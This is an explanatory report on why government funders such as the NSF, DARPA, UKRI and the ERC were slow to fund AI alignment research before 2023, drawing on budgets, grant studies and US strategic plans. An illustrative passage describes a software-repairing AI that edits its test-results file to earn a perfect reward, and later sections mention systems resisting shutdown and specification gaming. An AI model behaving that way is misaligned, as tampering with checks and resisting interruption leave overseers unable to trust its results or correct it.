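# Why government science funders were slow to support AI safety research before 2023

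## What public science funders do and what counts as AI safety research

Public science funders are government bodies that spend tax money on research, most of it done by people who work elsewhere. In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF) supports nearly all the sciences, and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) supports work with a military purpose. The NSF's closest counterparts in Europe are UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) and the European Union's European Research Council (ERC). All four were funding research on artificial intelligence (AI) by the late 2010s, but before 2023 they ran almost no funding competitions on AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their designers or users intend. A US federal plan had already named the subject in 2016.

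### Two kinds of funder

Some funders are investigator-led. Researchers propose their own projects, other researchers rate the proposals, and the funder pays for the best of them. The NSF works mainly this way. The ERC is more purely investigator-led. Under its founding principles, reproduced in *EXCELLENT SCIENCE* on CORDIS, the EU's research database, scientific excellence is the sole criterion for a grant and the council works "bottom-up", without fixing topics in advance. UKRI is only partly investigator-led. According to its *Our organisation*, it consists of seven research councils, a body for English universities and another for business innovation. UKRI describes its executive committee as balancing investigator-led grants against targeted research in areas such as national priorities.

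A mission agency sets its own technical goals and hires teams to meet them. DARPA says on its website that its mission is to "create and prevent technological surprise" for national security. It has about 100 program managers, who usually stay three to five years. The Computing Community Consortium, a US body that represents computing researchers, describes a new manager's main task as developing a new program as quickly as possible. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does the same for the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *Our Program Managers*, the agency's managers think up the program, choose the milestones and devise the tests for judging the teams' results.

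*Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* (Congressional Research Service, 2021) compares how DARPA and the NSF choose research to fund. A DARPA manager may ask outside scientists to review a proposal but need not, and can start a program once the office director and the agency's director agree. NSF program officers, who run the agency's programs and recommend awards, generally inherit a program from a predecessor. They must have panels of outside researchers review competing proposals, and they choose mainly by the panel's ranking. The NSF's own description gives its officers somewhat more discretion. It warns applicants that a full set of "excellent" scores does not guarantee funding, and says officers also consider whether a risky project might transform a field or build up a new one. An NSF officer who cared about an unusual subject could therefore in principle favor a proposal that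 reviewers had ranked lower, though starting a whole program on that subject was a bigger undertaking.

DARPA was willing to fund strange subjects, but each needed a manager who wanted it and a reason related to defense. In the 1970s the agency paid for research on telepathy and psychokinesis. It also paid for a "mechanical elephant" to carry loads through the jungles of Vietnam, until a later director called it a "damn fool" project and ended it.

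Because of these differences, the lack of a call means different things at different funders. A call is a funder's published invitation to propose research (the NSF's word is solicitation), and a dedicated call here means one that is explicitly about AI safety, not AI in general. The ERC issues no calls by topic for its main grants, so the lack of one on alignment is very weak evidence of the council's attitude. Alignment researchers could have applied in any year, and it is more useful to know who applied and how their applications fared. If DARPA had no program on a subject, either no manager proposed one or the directors turned it down. The lack of a dedicated call at the NSF is harder to interpret, because researchers could apply to a general AI program without one.

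### One dollar, from Congress to a laboratory

The NSF has no laboratories of its own and spends its money through grants. In fiscal year 2023, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023, Congress gave it $9,539 million, including what the NSF's budget table lists as $7,631 million for research. The agency divides the research money among directorates, each responsible for a group of related sciences. The directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE) had $1,036 million, according to the NSF's *Directorate for Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE)*. Within CISE, the division of Information and Intelligent Systems, which covers machine learning, language technology and robotics, had $218 million.

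Within the divisions, program officers run programs and invite proposals through calls. In 2023, three CISE divisions jointly issued the NSF's first call dedicated to AI safety, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, which offered $10 million a year for two years. Applicants could request up to $800,000 for smaller projects lasting up to three years, and up to $1.5 million for larger projects lasting up to four.

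A university then submits a proposal on behalf of a faculty member, the principal investigator, who is responsible for the project. Usually at least three outside reviewers read it. The program officer recommends whether to fund it, the division director approves or refuses, and a grants officer, the only person who can commit the agency's money, signs the award. One of the first grants under the 2023 call, in the smaller category, went to Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania's robotics laboratory, as the laboratory reported in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (2023).

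| Step, fiscal 2023 | Amount | Out of each NSF dollar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Congress to the NSF | $9,539 million | 100 cents |
| Research account | $7,631 million | 80 cents |
| CISE directorate | $1,036 million | 11 cents |
| Information and Intelligent Systems division | $218 million | 2.3 cents |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call | $10 million | 0.1 cents |
| One smaller grant, over up to three years | up to $0.8 million | under 0.01 cents |

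The shares in the last two rows are approximate because the call drew on three divisions and some of its money came from two private philanthropic partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, rather than from Congress.

In Britain, a minister is closer to the decision about how to divide the money. UKRI's committees recommend a mix of investments to its executive committee, which advises the board, which in turn advises the Secretary of State on how to distribute the total. In both countries, several layers of officials narrow the choice of subjects before researchers see a call for proposals.

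### How much these funders spend

GovCIO Media's *NSF Funded 500 New AI Programs in 2023 With More to Come* reports that NSF staff told a conference the agency had put more than $800 million into AI-related activities in fiscal 2023, with about 500 new projects. A later NSF budget table gives $636 million for fiscal 2024, but the total depends on what is counted as AI, and a difference in definition seems more likely than a one-fifth fall in spending. The first dedicated AI safety call, at $10 million a year, equals between one and two percent of either total.

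Other agencies also spend a good deal on AI research. NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research across agencies, reports $3,122 million for AI research and development in fiscal 2023. But the NSF matters more to researchers seeking grants than its share of that total suggests. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen, 2023) counted 19,459 competitive grants for AI, meaning grants that an agency awards for a specific project, between 2017 and May 2023. About 8,800 came from the NSF and 2,300 from the Navy, which ranked second. The government-wide number stayed at roughly 3,200 a year. The NSF was the most obvious place to apply for an American computer scientist who wanted to study alignment without depending on a company or a private foundation.

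The other funders are of comparable size, though the sums below cover every science or technology they support:

- DARPA had $3.5 billion in fiscal 2021.
- UKRI had £7.9 billion in 2022–23, by the figures that UKRI published with its three-year budget.
- The ERC has €16 billion for the seven years 2021–2027, according to the European Research Council's *Facts and figures*.

The European Research Council's *Frontier research for Artificial Intelligence* lists 1,048 of the council's AI projects between 2007 and 2022, worth about €2 billion. AI's share of all the council's projects reached nearly 15 percent in 2021. A general shortage of public money for AI therefore cannot explain the lack of calls on alignment, since the funders had AI budgets and spent them on other AI subjects.

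### Alignment, and two meanings of "AI safety"

Many AI systems learn by reinforcement. The system tries an action, a program scores the result with a number called the reward, and training adjusts the system so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The designers want the system to do the task well, but the training procedure uses only the reward.

Suppose a company trains a system to repair faulty software and sets the reward to the share of tests that the repaired software passes. If the system can also write to the file that holds the test results, it can get a perfect score by either repairing the software or editing the file, and editing may well be easier. If it happens to edit the file during training, it gets the same reward as for a real repair, so training reinforces the editing and the system learns to tamper with its reward signal.

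The system is competent and the score is perfect, but the software is still faulty. In its 2023 call, the NSF listed this type of failure, which it called "competently achieving unintended objectives", among the undesirable behaviors it wanted researchers to prevent. It distinguished this from "overt blunders like prediction errors and system crashes".

In this example, the designers can solve the problem by removing access to the file. Alignment research mostly concerns cases with no such easy fix. A more capable system may find a way to get the reward that its designers never thought of, or produce work so complicated that people cannot judge it well enough to score it. The definition of alignment therefore includes systems that do not exist yet.

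A program that reads medical scans but fails on images from a new hospital has the right goal but can't achieve it under unfamiliar conditions. It lacks robustness, the ability to keep working on unusual or hostile inputs. Robustness and alignment overlap, since a system can pursue the intended goal in training and a different one in new conditions, but a researcher can spend a career on robustness without studying what goals a system pursues.

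"AI safety research" can mean a small field or a very large one. In the wide sense, it is any work that makes AI systems more reliable, understandable or secure, whatever the motive. In the narrow sense, it is work explicitly intended to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, including alignment research. For example, two laboratories might use the same methods to study what goes on inside a neural network, one to help doctors decide when to trust a diagnosis and the other to catch a system that conceals its aims. Both do safety research in the wide sense, but only the second does in the narrow sense. Because the narrow sense depends on purpose, a short public summary of a grant may not be enough to classify it.

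Official vocabulary makes the sorting harder. Governments usually speak of trustworthy AI, an umbrella term for AI that is reliable, safe, secure, explainable, fair and respectful of privacy. The NSF's description of its Information and Intelligent Systems division uses "trustworthy artificial intelligence" to cover nearly all of the division's AI research, including deep learning, machine learning, language technologies, robotics and computer vision. In federal accounts, NITRD sorts AI spending into twelve categories, none of which is for safety. The closest thing to alignment is an example in a note to the table, about attackers who exploit flaws in an AI system's goals, which NITRD presents as a cybersecurity problem.

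Much of the dispute over whether public funders were slow to support AI safety research depends on which of the two senses of the term people mean. The claim is hard to defend in the wide sense, because funders paid for work on reliability and security throughout the period. It is more convincing in the narrow sense, where the amounts are small enough that including or excluding a few borderline grants can change the estimate.

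### Timeline

- 2014: The EU opens Horizon 2020, its research program for the years to 2020, with the ERC as one part of it.
- 2015: The Future of Life Institute, a private nonprofit, awards grants for AI safety research, largely with money from Elon Musk.
- October 2016: A US federal research plan names long-term AI safety as a subject for research.
- April 2018: UKRI begins work as the umbrella body for Britain's research councils.
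- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- February 2023: The NSF publishes its first dedicated call.
- November 2023: The British government announces its AI Safety Institute.
- Fiscal year 2026: The NSF's budget request makes AI one of three priorities, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

The NSF's call came more than six years after the 2016 federal plan. In that time, alignment could have been left out when officials set priorities, when program officers wrote calls for proposals, or when panels scored applications. Grants may also have been too small to buy the computing power the work needed, or few of the researchers who cared about alignment may have applied.

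## How much public money went to AI safety before 2023

The NSF had not published a breakdown showing how much of its AI money went to safety, so outsiders have had to estimate it from descriptions of individual grants. The most detailed estimate is *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group in Washington. It covers grants from the NSF's computing directorate, CISE, in fiscal years 2018 to 2022.

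### What the NSF funded under other names

The federation's researchers searched the NSF's award database for terms such as "machine learning", "computer vision" and "reinforcement learning". They accepted many false hits to miss as few AI grants as possible, and got about 1,000 awards for each year. They drew 100 of these at random per year, 500 in all, read the titles and abstracts, and assigned each grant a main purpose and sometimes a second or third.

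Four of the purposes counted as trustworthy AI: robustness and safety, interpretability (making a system's workings understandable to people), fairness, and privacy. The other two were improving what AI systems can do and applying existing AI to another field, such as climate science. Grants that were not really about AI were excluded at this stage.

Grants mainly for trustworthy AI received about 10 to 15 percent of the AI grant money in a typical year, with no overall trend. Robustness received about 6 percent, and interpretability and fairness about 2 percent each. Including grants that focused partly on trustworthy AI raises its share over the five years to about 18 percent.

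The federation puts the NSF's AI spending at nearly $800 million a year, and 10 to 15 percent of that is $80 million to $120 million. That range is too high for the period, because the $800 million covers the whole agency and is close to the fiscal 2023 figure, while the percentages describe one directorate in earlier years. But even a quarter of it would be $20 million to $30 million a year, so the NSF did not ignore safety in the wide sense.

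The study's final figures for privacy research are inconsistent. In the summary, privacy rises from 0.1 percent of AI money to about 5 percent, but in the body it rises from under 1 percent in 2018 to over 6 percent in 2022. A rise of about five points should also have pushed up the total unless the other three categories fell, and the federation found no clear trend in any of those three.

Small samples probably explain much of this. Fewer than 100 grants per year remained after the false hits dropped out. Even with 100 grants, a 2 percent share would mean about two hits, which is compatible with a true share anywhere from 0.2 to 7 percent. Over five years, ten hits in 500 grants would narrow the range to roughly 1 to 4 percent. These ranges treat all grants as equal in size, but the study's percentages are shares of money, so a single large award could distort them further. The five-year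 averages are therefore much more reliable than the year-to-year changes. The researchers ask readers to treat the estimates cautiously.

Sorting by abstract also misses aims that appear only in the full proposal, and it may overcount because applicants have a reason to mention whatever quality the agency is promoting. A bigger problem for measuring alignment research is that it had no category of its own. The "robustness and safety" category covered both robustness and the search for possible failures. The study's example is a project on choosing training data so that a vision system learns reliable patterns instead of accidental ones. A grant on systems that tamper with their own reward would presumably have fallen into the same category. The 6 percent is therefore a rough ceiling for alignment research, and the true share was probably far lower.

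Programs dedicated to some aspect of trustworthy AI came to only about $20 million a year, or 2.5 percent of the agency's AI funding. The 2023 safety call made up about half of that, so the amount before 2023 was presumably closer to $10 million. Most of the money for trustworthy AI must have gone through general programs to researchers who chose the topic themselves.

### What the explicit safety field spent

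Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, added up the budgets of organizations that explicitly worked to reduce the risk that superintelligent machines would end or permanently cripple human civilization. In 2014 the total was $1.75 million, nearly all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. It rose to $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, when more than 50 organizations had some program on the subject. Most of the money for technical research at universities came through the private Future of Life Institute.

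One percent of the NSF's later AI spending is $8 million, more than this entire field spent in 2016. But Farquhar's count barely overlaps with the federation's, because Farquhar left out anyone who worked on verification, auditing or transparency for other reasons, which excludes most of what the federation counted. Farquhar's total does include activities that a science funder would not regard as research, such as outreach and training in rational thinking. One training organization may have accounted for over 10 percent of the spending forecast for 2017.

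The company figures are rough because Farquhar assumed that each safety researcher cost a firm $300,000 a year, including computing. A researcher who left a lightly funded charity for OpenAI could therefore raise the field's measured spending by about ten times their old cost without doing any more work. Several researchers moved from nonprofits to companies in 2016, so the doubling in measured spending that year overstates the growth in research.

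Private money grew quickly over the next few years. Estimates for the largest sources around 2023 are:

| Source | Estimated money for AI safety | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open Philanthropy | $46 million | 2023 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30 million | 2023 |
| FTX Future Fund | $32 million | February to August 2022 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $4 million | 2023 |
| Safety teams at four AI companies | $32 million (range 19 to 54) | per year |
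| Academic research outside these donors | $1 million (range 0.2 to 64) | per year |

Adding these rows does not give an accurate total. The Long-Term Future Fund gets part of its money from the two largest donors, and some recipients of FTX fund grants had to return them after the fund closed when its parent company went bankrupt in November 2022. The estimate for academic research has by far the widest range, from $1 million to $64 million a year, because it depends on which academics count as working on safety. Public funders had almost no role in the narrow field if the low figure is right, but were as important as the private donors if the high one is.

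Governments appear to have overtaken philanthropy around 2023, but this depends on how one British budget is counted. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million, or about $125 million, for a taskforce on large AI models. Together with the NSF's $10 million, that exceeds the $80 million or so that the three surviving philanthropic funds in the table gave that year. But the British sum was for the whole program, not a single year. If it is spread over four years, public money comes to about $41 million in 2023, and philanthropy is still well ahead.

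Philanthropic funding for AI safety still exceeds government funding over a longer period. Itemized grants and announced program budgets come to about $764 million through mid-2026, of which roughly $415 million is from philanthropy and $339 million from governments. The government total includes a five-year Canadian budget and a four-year Australian one, so some of that money was still unspent. The philanthropic total is also too low, because it includes only $177 million from Open Philanthropy, whose annual totals add up to about $305 million.

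The same records show almost no government money before 2023, partly because they are incomplete. DARPA's program on defending AI against deception and IARPA's program on AI systems with hidden flaws both began well before 2023, but the records include the first only for fiscal 2024, at $10 million, and give no amount for the second. Governments did begin in 2023 to fund AI safety by name and on a scale that private donors could not easily match.

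### How much did academics contribute by accident?

A researcher can help with alignment without intending to, and none of the narrow counts includes such work. Leech (2020), in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, tried to estimate it. The starting point is the number of academic computer scientists who work on AI, somewhere between 84,000 and 103,000. Leech then estimates the fraction of their work that is relevant to alignment:

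SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- SR is the safety-relevant fraction of all academic AI work.
- C is the fraction of AI work that goes into capabilities, that is, making systems more able.
- S is the fraction that goes into short-term safety, meaning the safety of present systems.
- CS is the fraction of capabilities work that also helps with short-term safety.
- SL is the fraction of short-term safety work that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of far more capable systems.

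Suppose there are 90,000 researchers, C is 0.9, S is 0.02, and CS and SL are both 0.1. (These are round numbers for illustration, not Leech's own estimates.) The capabilities term is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the short-term safety term is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002. SR is therefore 0.011, or 990 researchers. Leech also discounts this work by 80 percent, assuming that a unit of it is worth a fifth as much as a unit of work aimed at alignment. That leaves the equivalent of 198 people.

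The field of people working on AI safety deliberately was smaller than that. Leech cites an annual review that covered about 110 AI researchers who published in 2019, most of them in or near the safety community, and counts 37 full-time safety researchers who posted on the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. On these numbers, academics who weren't trying to work on safety contributed more to it than the researchers who were.

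The result is very sensitive to SL, which multiplies both terms. If SL is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the 990 researchers become 99, and the discount reduces them to about 20. The result is less sensitive to S. Raising S to 0.12, in line with the federation's estimate for trustworthy AI, and lowering C to 0.88 to offset the increase gives about 1,900 researchers, roughly double the original figure. More than four fifths of the original 990 come from the capabilities term, so most of the supposed contribution to safety is a by-product of making AI more capable.

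The same fractions give a rough estimate of the public money involved. Out of the $800 million a year that the NSF spent on AI, an SR of 0.011 is $8.8 million, or $1.8 million after the discount. With the lower value of SL, it is $0.9 million before the discount and less than $0.2 million after it. These figures are based on guesses, but even the highest is about one percent of the NSF's AI spending.

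Leech argued that the overlap was substantial partly because interpretability was central to six of eleven alignment proposals that the researcher Evan Hubinger had reviewed. Academics had also invented methods that safety researchers later adopted, such as inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers a person's goal from their behavior.

The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied in the comments that alignment "probably requires really focused attention", and that people trying to do something else will probably not help much with some of the core problems. Shlegeris gave Leech's view about a 30 percent chance of being roughly right, but guessed that the deliberate safety community did about 70 percent of the work, weighted by value. If that community had 100 researchers and there were 990 academics in adjacent areas, each academic's work would be worth about 4 percent of a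 safety researcher's, a discount of 96 percent rather than 80.

Shlegeris also pointed to Leech's own examples, nine academic contributions from about two decades. Leech rated two pieces of work by the safety community in 2019 alone as more significant than those nine. Leech answered that the nine were just the ones that had come to mind.

Another commenter gave a reason why adjacent work might not transfer to alignment. Formal methods can prove that a program meets a specification, and several universities were applying them to AI. But nobody can yet write a specification for "is aligned" or "does not manipulate people", so formal methods can't prove that a system has either property until somebody does. Other commenters were less sure how much value would be lost. One thought that ignorance of the larger problem might reduce the value of a researcher's work by 10 percent, or by 98 percent.

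Leech agreed that weighting the work by value would be better than counting people, and suggested that the disagreement might be about how well general research skills transfer to alignment. The critics seem to have the stronger case on problems that arise only with very capable systems, since other fields have little reason to study them. The model is more plausible for interpretability, because a tool for looking inside a network can be useful whatever its inventor intended. Even so, an NSF grant for such a tool would help with alignment only if someone then used the tool for that purpose.

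### Safety papers as a share of AI papers

Publication counts offer a check on these estimates, although they don't separate publicly funded research from work by companies. *The state of global AI safety research*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, reports about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022. Annual output roughly quadrupled over that period but was still only 2 percent of AI research. The Observatory's update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. The share was again about 2 percent because the rest of AI research was growing too.

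Staff at Georgetown got these numbers by labeling a sample of articles by hand, writing rules based largely on keywords, and training a program to classify the rest. The Emerging Technology Observatory defines safety broadly, including robustness, explainability, bias, testing, alignment, and research on AI systems that cooperate with people. Unlike the federation's study, it excludes most work on privacy.

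The share was higher in the United States. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024), 5 percent of the 172,621 AI papers by American authors between 2017 and 2021 were about safety, or about 8,600 papers. Excluding privacy research, the federation's estimate for the NSF is about 10 percent of grant money. The NSF may have favored these subjects more than American researchers in general did, or the federation's sorters may have counted more work as safety than Georgetown's program did. The methods are too different to tell. But the comparison gives no sign that the NSF lagged behind the rest of American AI research on safety, broadly defined.

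Semafor also notes that the Georgetown center that produced the count had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, which wants more safety research and might prefer a low figure. But the broad definition raises the figure, so a bias in the donor's favor seems unlikely.

Two other counts from the same center differ widely because they used different methods. *Who Cares About Trust?* (Toney and Probasco, 2023) searched titles and abstracts for 13 terms from an official US description of trustworthy AI, such as "reliable", "safety" and "privacy". It found that 14 percent of AI papers contained at least one of these terms, but warns that many of those papers are irrelevant. Earlier work, for instance, had turned up papers on using AI to check whether cyclists wear helmets. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) grouped papers by their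 citations of one another, used readings of samples from the groups, and put the share at less than 1 percent.

| Count | What it includes | Share of AI papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toney and Probasco | Any of 13 trustworthy-AI terms, 2010–2021 | 14% |
| Semafor, from Georgetown data | Broad definition, American authors, 2017–2021 | 5% |
| Emerging Technology Observatory | Broad definition, worldwide, 2017–2022 | 2% |
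| Toner and Acharya | Eight groups of papers linked by citations | under 1% |

Alignment is a small part of even the lowest figure. The eight groups that Toner and Acharya identified contained 15,197 papers: about 6,150 in groups on robustness, 5,000 on interpretability and 4,040 on reward learning, in which a system learns what its goal should be instead of receiving it from a programmer. Reward learning is the closest of the three to alignment, and its groups contained about 0.2 percent of the 1.9 million papers in AI-related groups. Much of that research was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to individual users.

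In 2019 the three main machine-learning conferences accepted only nine papers on risks from advanced AI, or 0.3 percent of the total, judging by a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Five of the nine had a connection to a safety organization or a private funder of the field.

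## How US research planning treated long-term AI safety, 2016 to 2022

A subject named in a US government research plan leads to a call for proposals only if an agency adopts it, funds it and assigns a program officer to write the call. Long-term AI safety was included in a plan but got no further. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science, held a series of workshops on AI and requested public comments in the summer of 2016.

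### The workshop and the comments

On June 28, 2016, OSTP and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop on controlling AI systems. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), many technical leaders thought that the main limit on using AI was a lack of confidence in its safety. The university's example was an autonomous vehicle crossing a highway construction zone on a rainy night. The organizers treated safety as a condition for using AI and did not mention systems that might become too capable for humans to supervise.

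People who controlled research money took part. The program in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) includes John Launchbury of DARPA, IARPA's director Jason Matheny, and Reid Simmons of the NSF. At a technical workshop the day before, Robert Rahmer of IARPA shared a session with Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain and first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a new paper on failures such as systems that game their own reward. All three agencies were therefore very likely aware of AI safety by then.

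The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment, collected some of the public comments in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. MIRI chose comments relevant to long-term safety, so they show the range of opinion but not how common each view was. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI wrote that AI systems would eventually need to learn what their users value, and argued that public funding could help researchers work on this "early rather than trying to react to serious problems after they occur".

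Nick Bostrom of the Future of Humanity Institute listed four topics as "shovel ready":

- Scalable oversight: keeping a learning system to its intended behavior when people can give it little or no feedback.
- Interruptibility: removing a system's incentive to resist when people try to stop it.
- Reward hacking: preventing a system from taking its objective so literally that it does damage, for instance by causing problems in order to earn rewards for solving them.
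- Value learning: inferring what people want without direct feedback from them, even though people are not perfectly rational.

These were technical questions about learning algorithms, and Bostrom cited published work on each. An interested program officer could have turned the list into a call for proposals with little rewriting.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's largest scientific society, also urged the government to fund research in a new discipline of "AI Safety Engineering". But it held that losing control of an AI system was no different from losing control of any other autonomous system, and said that most AI researchers were skeptical about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery wrote that superintelligence was decades away and might never come. The US Chamber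 of Commerce thought that fears of rogue AI rested on a misunderstanding of the technology.

A funder could follow AAAI's advice on funding and still neglect most of Bostrom's list. If controlling AI is an ordinary engineering problem, methods from aviation and other safety-critical industries should solve much of it. But those methods assume that the designers can state what the system should do, and value learning is for cases in which they can't.

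### Two reports in October 2016

In October the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science across federal agencies, published two reports. Long-term safety has its own heading in *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016), which sets out seven strategies for federally funded research. Under the strategy on safety and security is a passage called "Achieving long-term AI safety and value-alignment". It is two sentences long. The Council first raised the possibility of "recursive self-improvement", in which software makes substantial changes to itself, and then asked for four lines of research:

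- designs that monitor a system and check that its behavior still fits its designers' original goals;
- confinement, so that a system cannot get out while people are still evaluating it;
- value learning, in which a system infers its users' values, goals or intentions;
- value frameworks that provably withstand a system's changes to itself.

Of the four lines of research, only value learning is also on Bostrom's list, though confinement and interruptibility both concern keeping a system under human control. The Council tied all four to self-modifying software, which nobody expected soon. Yet a system can pursue the wrong goal without rewriting itself, like the software-repair system that edits its test results. The Council recognized this earlier in the same chapter, where it listed "goal misspecification" among the safety problems of AI systems in general. But the chapter's other research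 topics were explainability, trust, verification and security against attacks, none of which is mainly about getting the goal right. The closest request elsewhere, in the ethics chapter, was for training data with examples of preferred behavior in moral dilemmas. Most of the research the Council requested on wrong goals was therefore tied to self-modifying software.

The companion report, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), had a wider scope, including regulation, jobs and weapons. The Computing Research Association, which represents university departments and laboratories, noted that the research plan "received less press" than the companion report (CRA, 2016). The Council quoted the five problems from Amodei's paper at length in the companion report, including that a cleaning robot might disable its own vision to avoid finding any mess. In a few pages on superintelligence,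 the Council concluded that long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

### The argument for "little impact"

The Council based its case on three premises. The first was that general AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. The second was that the government should adopt almost the same policies in the near and medium term whether or not the fears were justified. The third was that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with the milder ones already visible in security, privacy and safety. The Council added that the government should meanwhile invest in research on longer-term capabilities and "how their challenges might be managed".

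The first premise had real support, since systems in 2016 were narrow and past forecasts had been poor. The National Science and Technology Council recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, and it took forty. But unreliable forecasts are as much a reason to doubt a late date as an early one. In the letter that opens the report, two White House officials called human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, meaning by late 2036. The report also cites a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents put the chance of such AI by 2040 at 50 percent or more. A respondent who gave even odds for 2040 could agree with the letter only by putting nearly all of that probability into the last four years. The Council rightly called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but it was less cautious about its own forecast.

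On the Council's own figures, funders needed to begin sometime between 2016 and the early 2020s, even for a date as late as 2036 or 2040. Researchers had told the Council that major advances in computer science often took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. Counting back 15 years from those dates gives 2021 and 2025, and funders would have needed several years before that to train doctoral students and build up research groups.

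The premise about identical policies is plausible for regulation, since nobody could have written useful rules for superintelligent systems in 2016, but it is weaker for research. A grant for protecting medical records does not produce a method for inferring human values, and even robustness research may contribute little, as the dispute over Leech's estimate showed. The Council seems to have recognized this, because the added clause makes an exception for long-term research. MIRI called the report "very promising" and singled out that clause.

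None of the report's recommendations included the clause in a usable form. Recommendation 13 is for the government to prioritize basic and long-term AI research, but it does not mention safety. Recommendation 19, on building a mature field of AI safety engineering, is addressed to AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies rather than to a funder.

The report recommended watching for signs of general AI. President Obama took a similar view in an interview with *Wired*, suggesting that future generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". This approach works only if the signs are clear and leave enough time for research. Researchers suggested to the Council that one milestone would be a system that could apply what it had learned to new tasks. A model trained to translate English into Spanish, for example, might quickly learn to translate Chinese into French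 or write poetry in Russian. Large language models came close to this within a few years. The Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023) described models that could be adapted to law, healthcare and science. The NSF had published its first dedicated call for safety research only three months earlier. Either the signs were hard to recognize, or recognizing them did not lead to research funding in time.

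The Council's ranking of priorities was reasonable on the evidence of 2016. There were no general systems to experiment on, and early research could easily have been wasted. Two of the plan's four lines of research, on monitoring self-modifying systems and on values that survive self-modification, depended on software that nobody could yet build. Read in full, the Council's position supports a small research program, which the Council left to others to set up. It never argued for spending nothing, and its argument would not have justified that, because value learning and reward hacking could be studied on existing algorithms at small cost. The Council put federal spending on unclassified AI research at $1.1 billion in 2015, and half of one percent of that would have been $5.5 million, nearly as much as the whole explicit safety field spent in 2016.

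### How much expert skepticism mattered

Expert opinion probably kept long-term safety a low priority. The Council based its timeline on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. When officials asked for comments again in 2018, AAAI (2018) repeated its earlier sentence about skeptical researchers word for word. The president and past president of the society, which had over 3,000 members, prepared the response. Reviewers from the same research community would normally assess AI proposals, so an NSF program officer had reason to expect little enthusiasm for a call for proposals on superintelligence.

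AAAI cited no survey for its claim about "most" researchers. In the survey the Council cited, 80 percent of respondents thought that human-level AI would eventually arrive, and most thought it would go on to surpass people. These findings suggest that opinion was more divided than AAAI implied, though they don't contradict its claim, since a researcher may expect such systems one day and still doubt Bostrom's account of them.

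The plan included long-term safety despite the skepticism, and the skeptics themselves asked for safety funding. In 2018 AAAI again called research on safer and more robust methods urgent, and it wanted new ways to keep systems that continue learning after release within safety limits. Skepticism can therefore help explain why funders chose robustness over alignment, but not why the NSF had no dedicated call on AI safety of any kind until 2023.

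### The updates of 2019 and 2023

The Trump administration revised the plan in June 2019, after nearly 50 organizations and individuals sent comments. *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019) repeats the earlier passage on long-term safety word for word. The new material in that chapter is mostly about attacks: inputs that fool a system, corrupted training data, and methods for extracting private information from a model. The Council also asked for ways to contain AI and evaluate its safety that would keep pace with its capabilities. This request is closer to the concerns of alignment researchers.

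A box in the same chapter lists what agencies had done for the safety strategy since 2016. The Department of Transportation had issued guidance on automated vehicles. IARPA had announced two programs on attacks against AI systems, and DARPA had announced one. The Department of Defense had committed to leading in "military ethics and AI safety". None of these was about value learning or any of the other three long-term lines of research. If an agency had started a program on them, it would probably have been listed in this box.

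OSTP asked for comments again in February 2022 and received over 60. According to the Executive Office of the President, a majority referred to the strategies on ethics or on safety. One comment came from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies extreme risks. Its *RFI Response* (2022) argued that research had to be "forward-looking", because some safety methods might keep working as AI advanced while others would need redesigning for more capable systems. It also called on planners to decide whose values a system should follow, because a system built to serve one person needs a different design from one built to serve society. It did not propose a budget or name an agency to do the work.

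The next update appeared in May 2023, and this time the passage changed completely:

| Element of the 2016 passage | 2019 | 2023 safety chapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heading on long-term safety and value-alignment | Kept | Removed |
| Danger from self-improving software | Kept | Widened to "existential risk" from general AI, by self-modification "or other means" |
| Monitoring against the designers' goals | Kept | Removed |
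| Confinement during evaluation | Kept | Removed |
| Value learning | Kept | Removed, but measures of "goal alignment" appear as an open question under security |
| Values that withstand self-modification | Kept | Removed |
| Specification gaming | Absent | Added |

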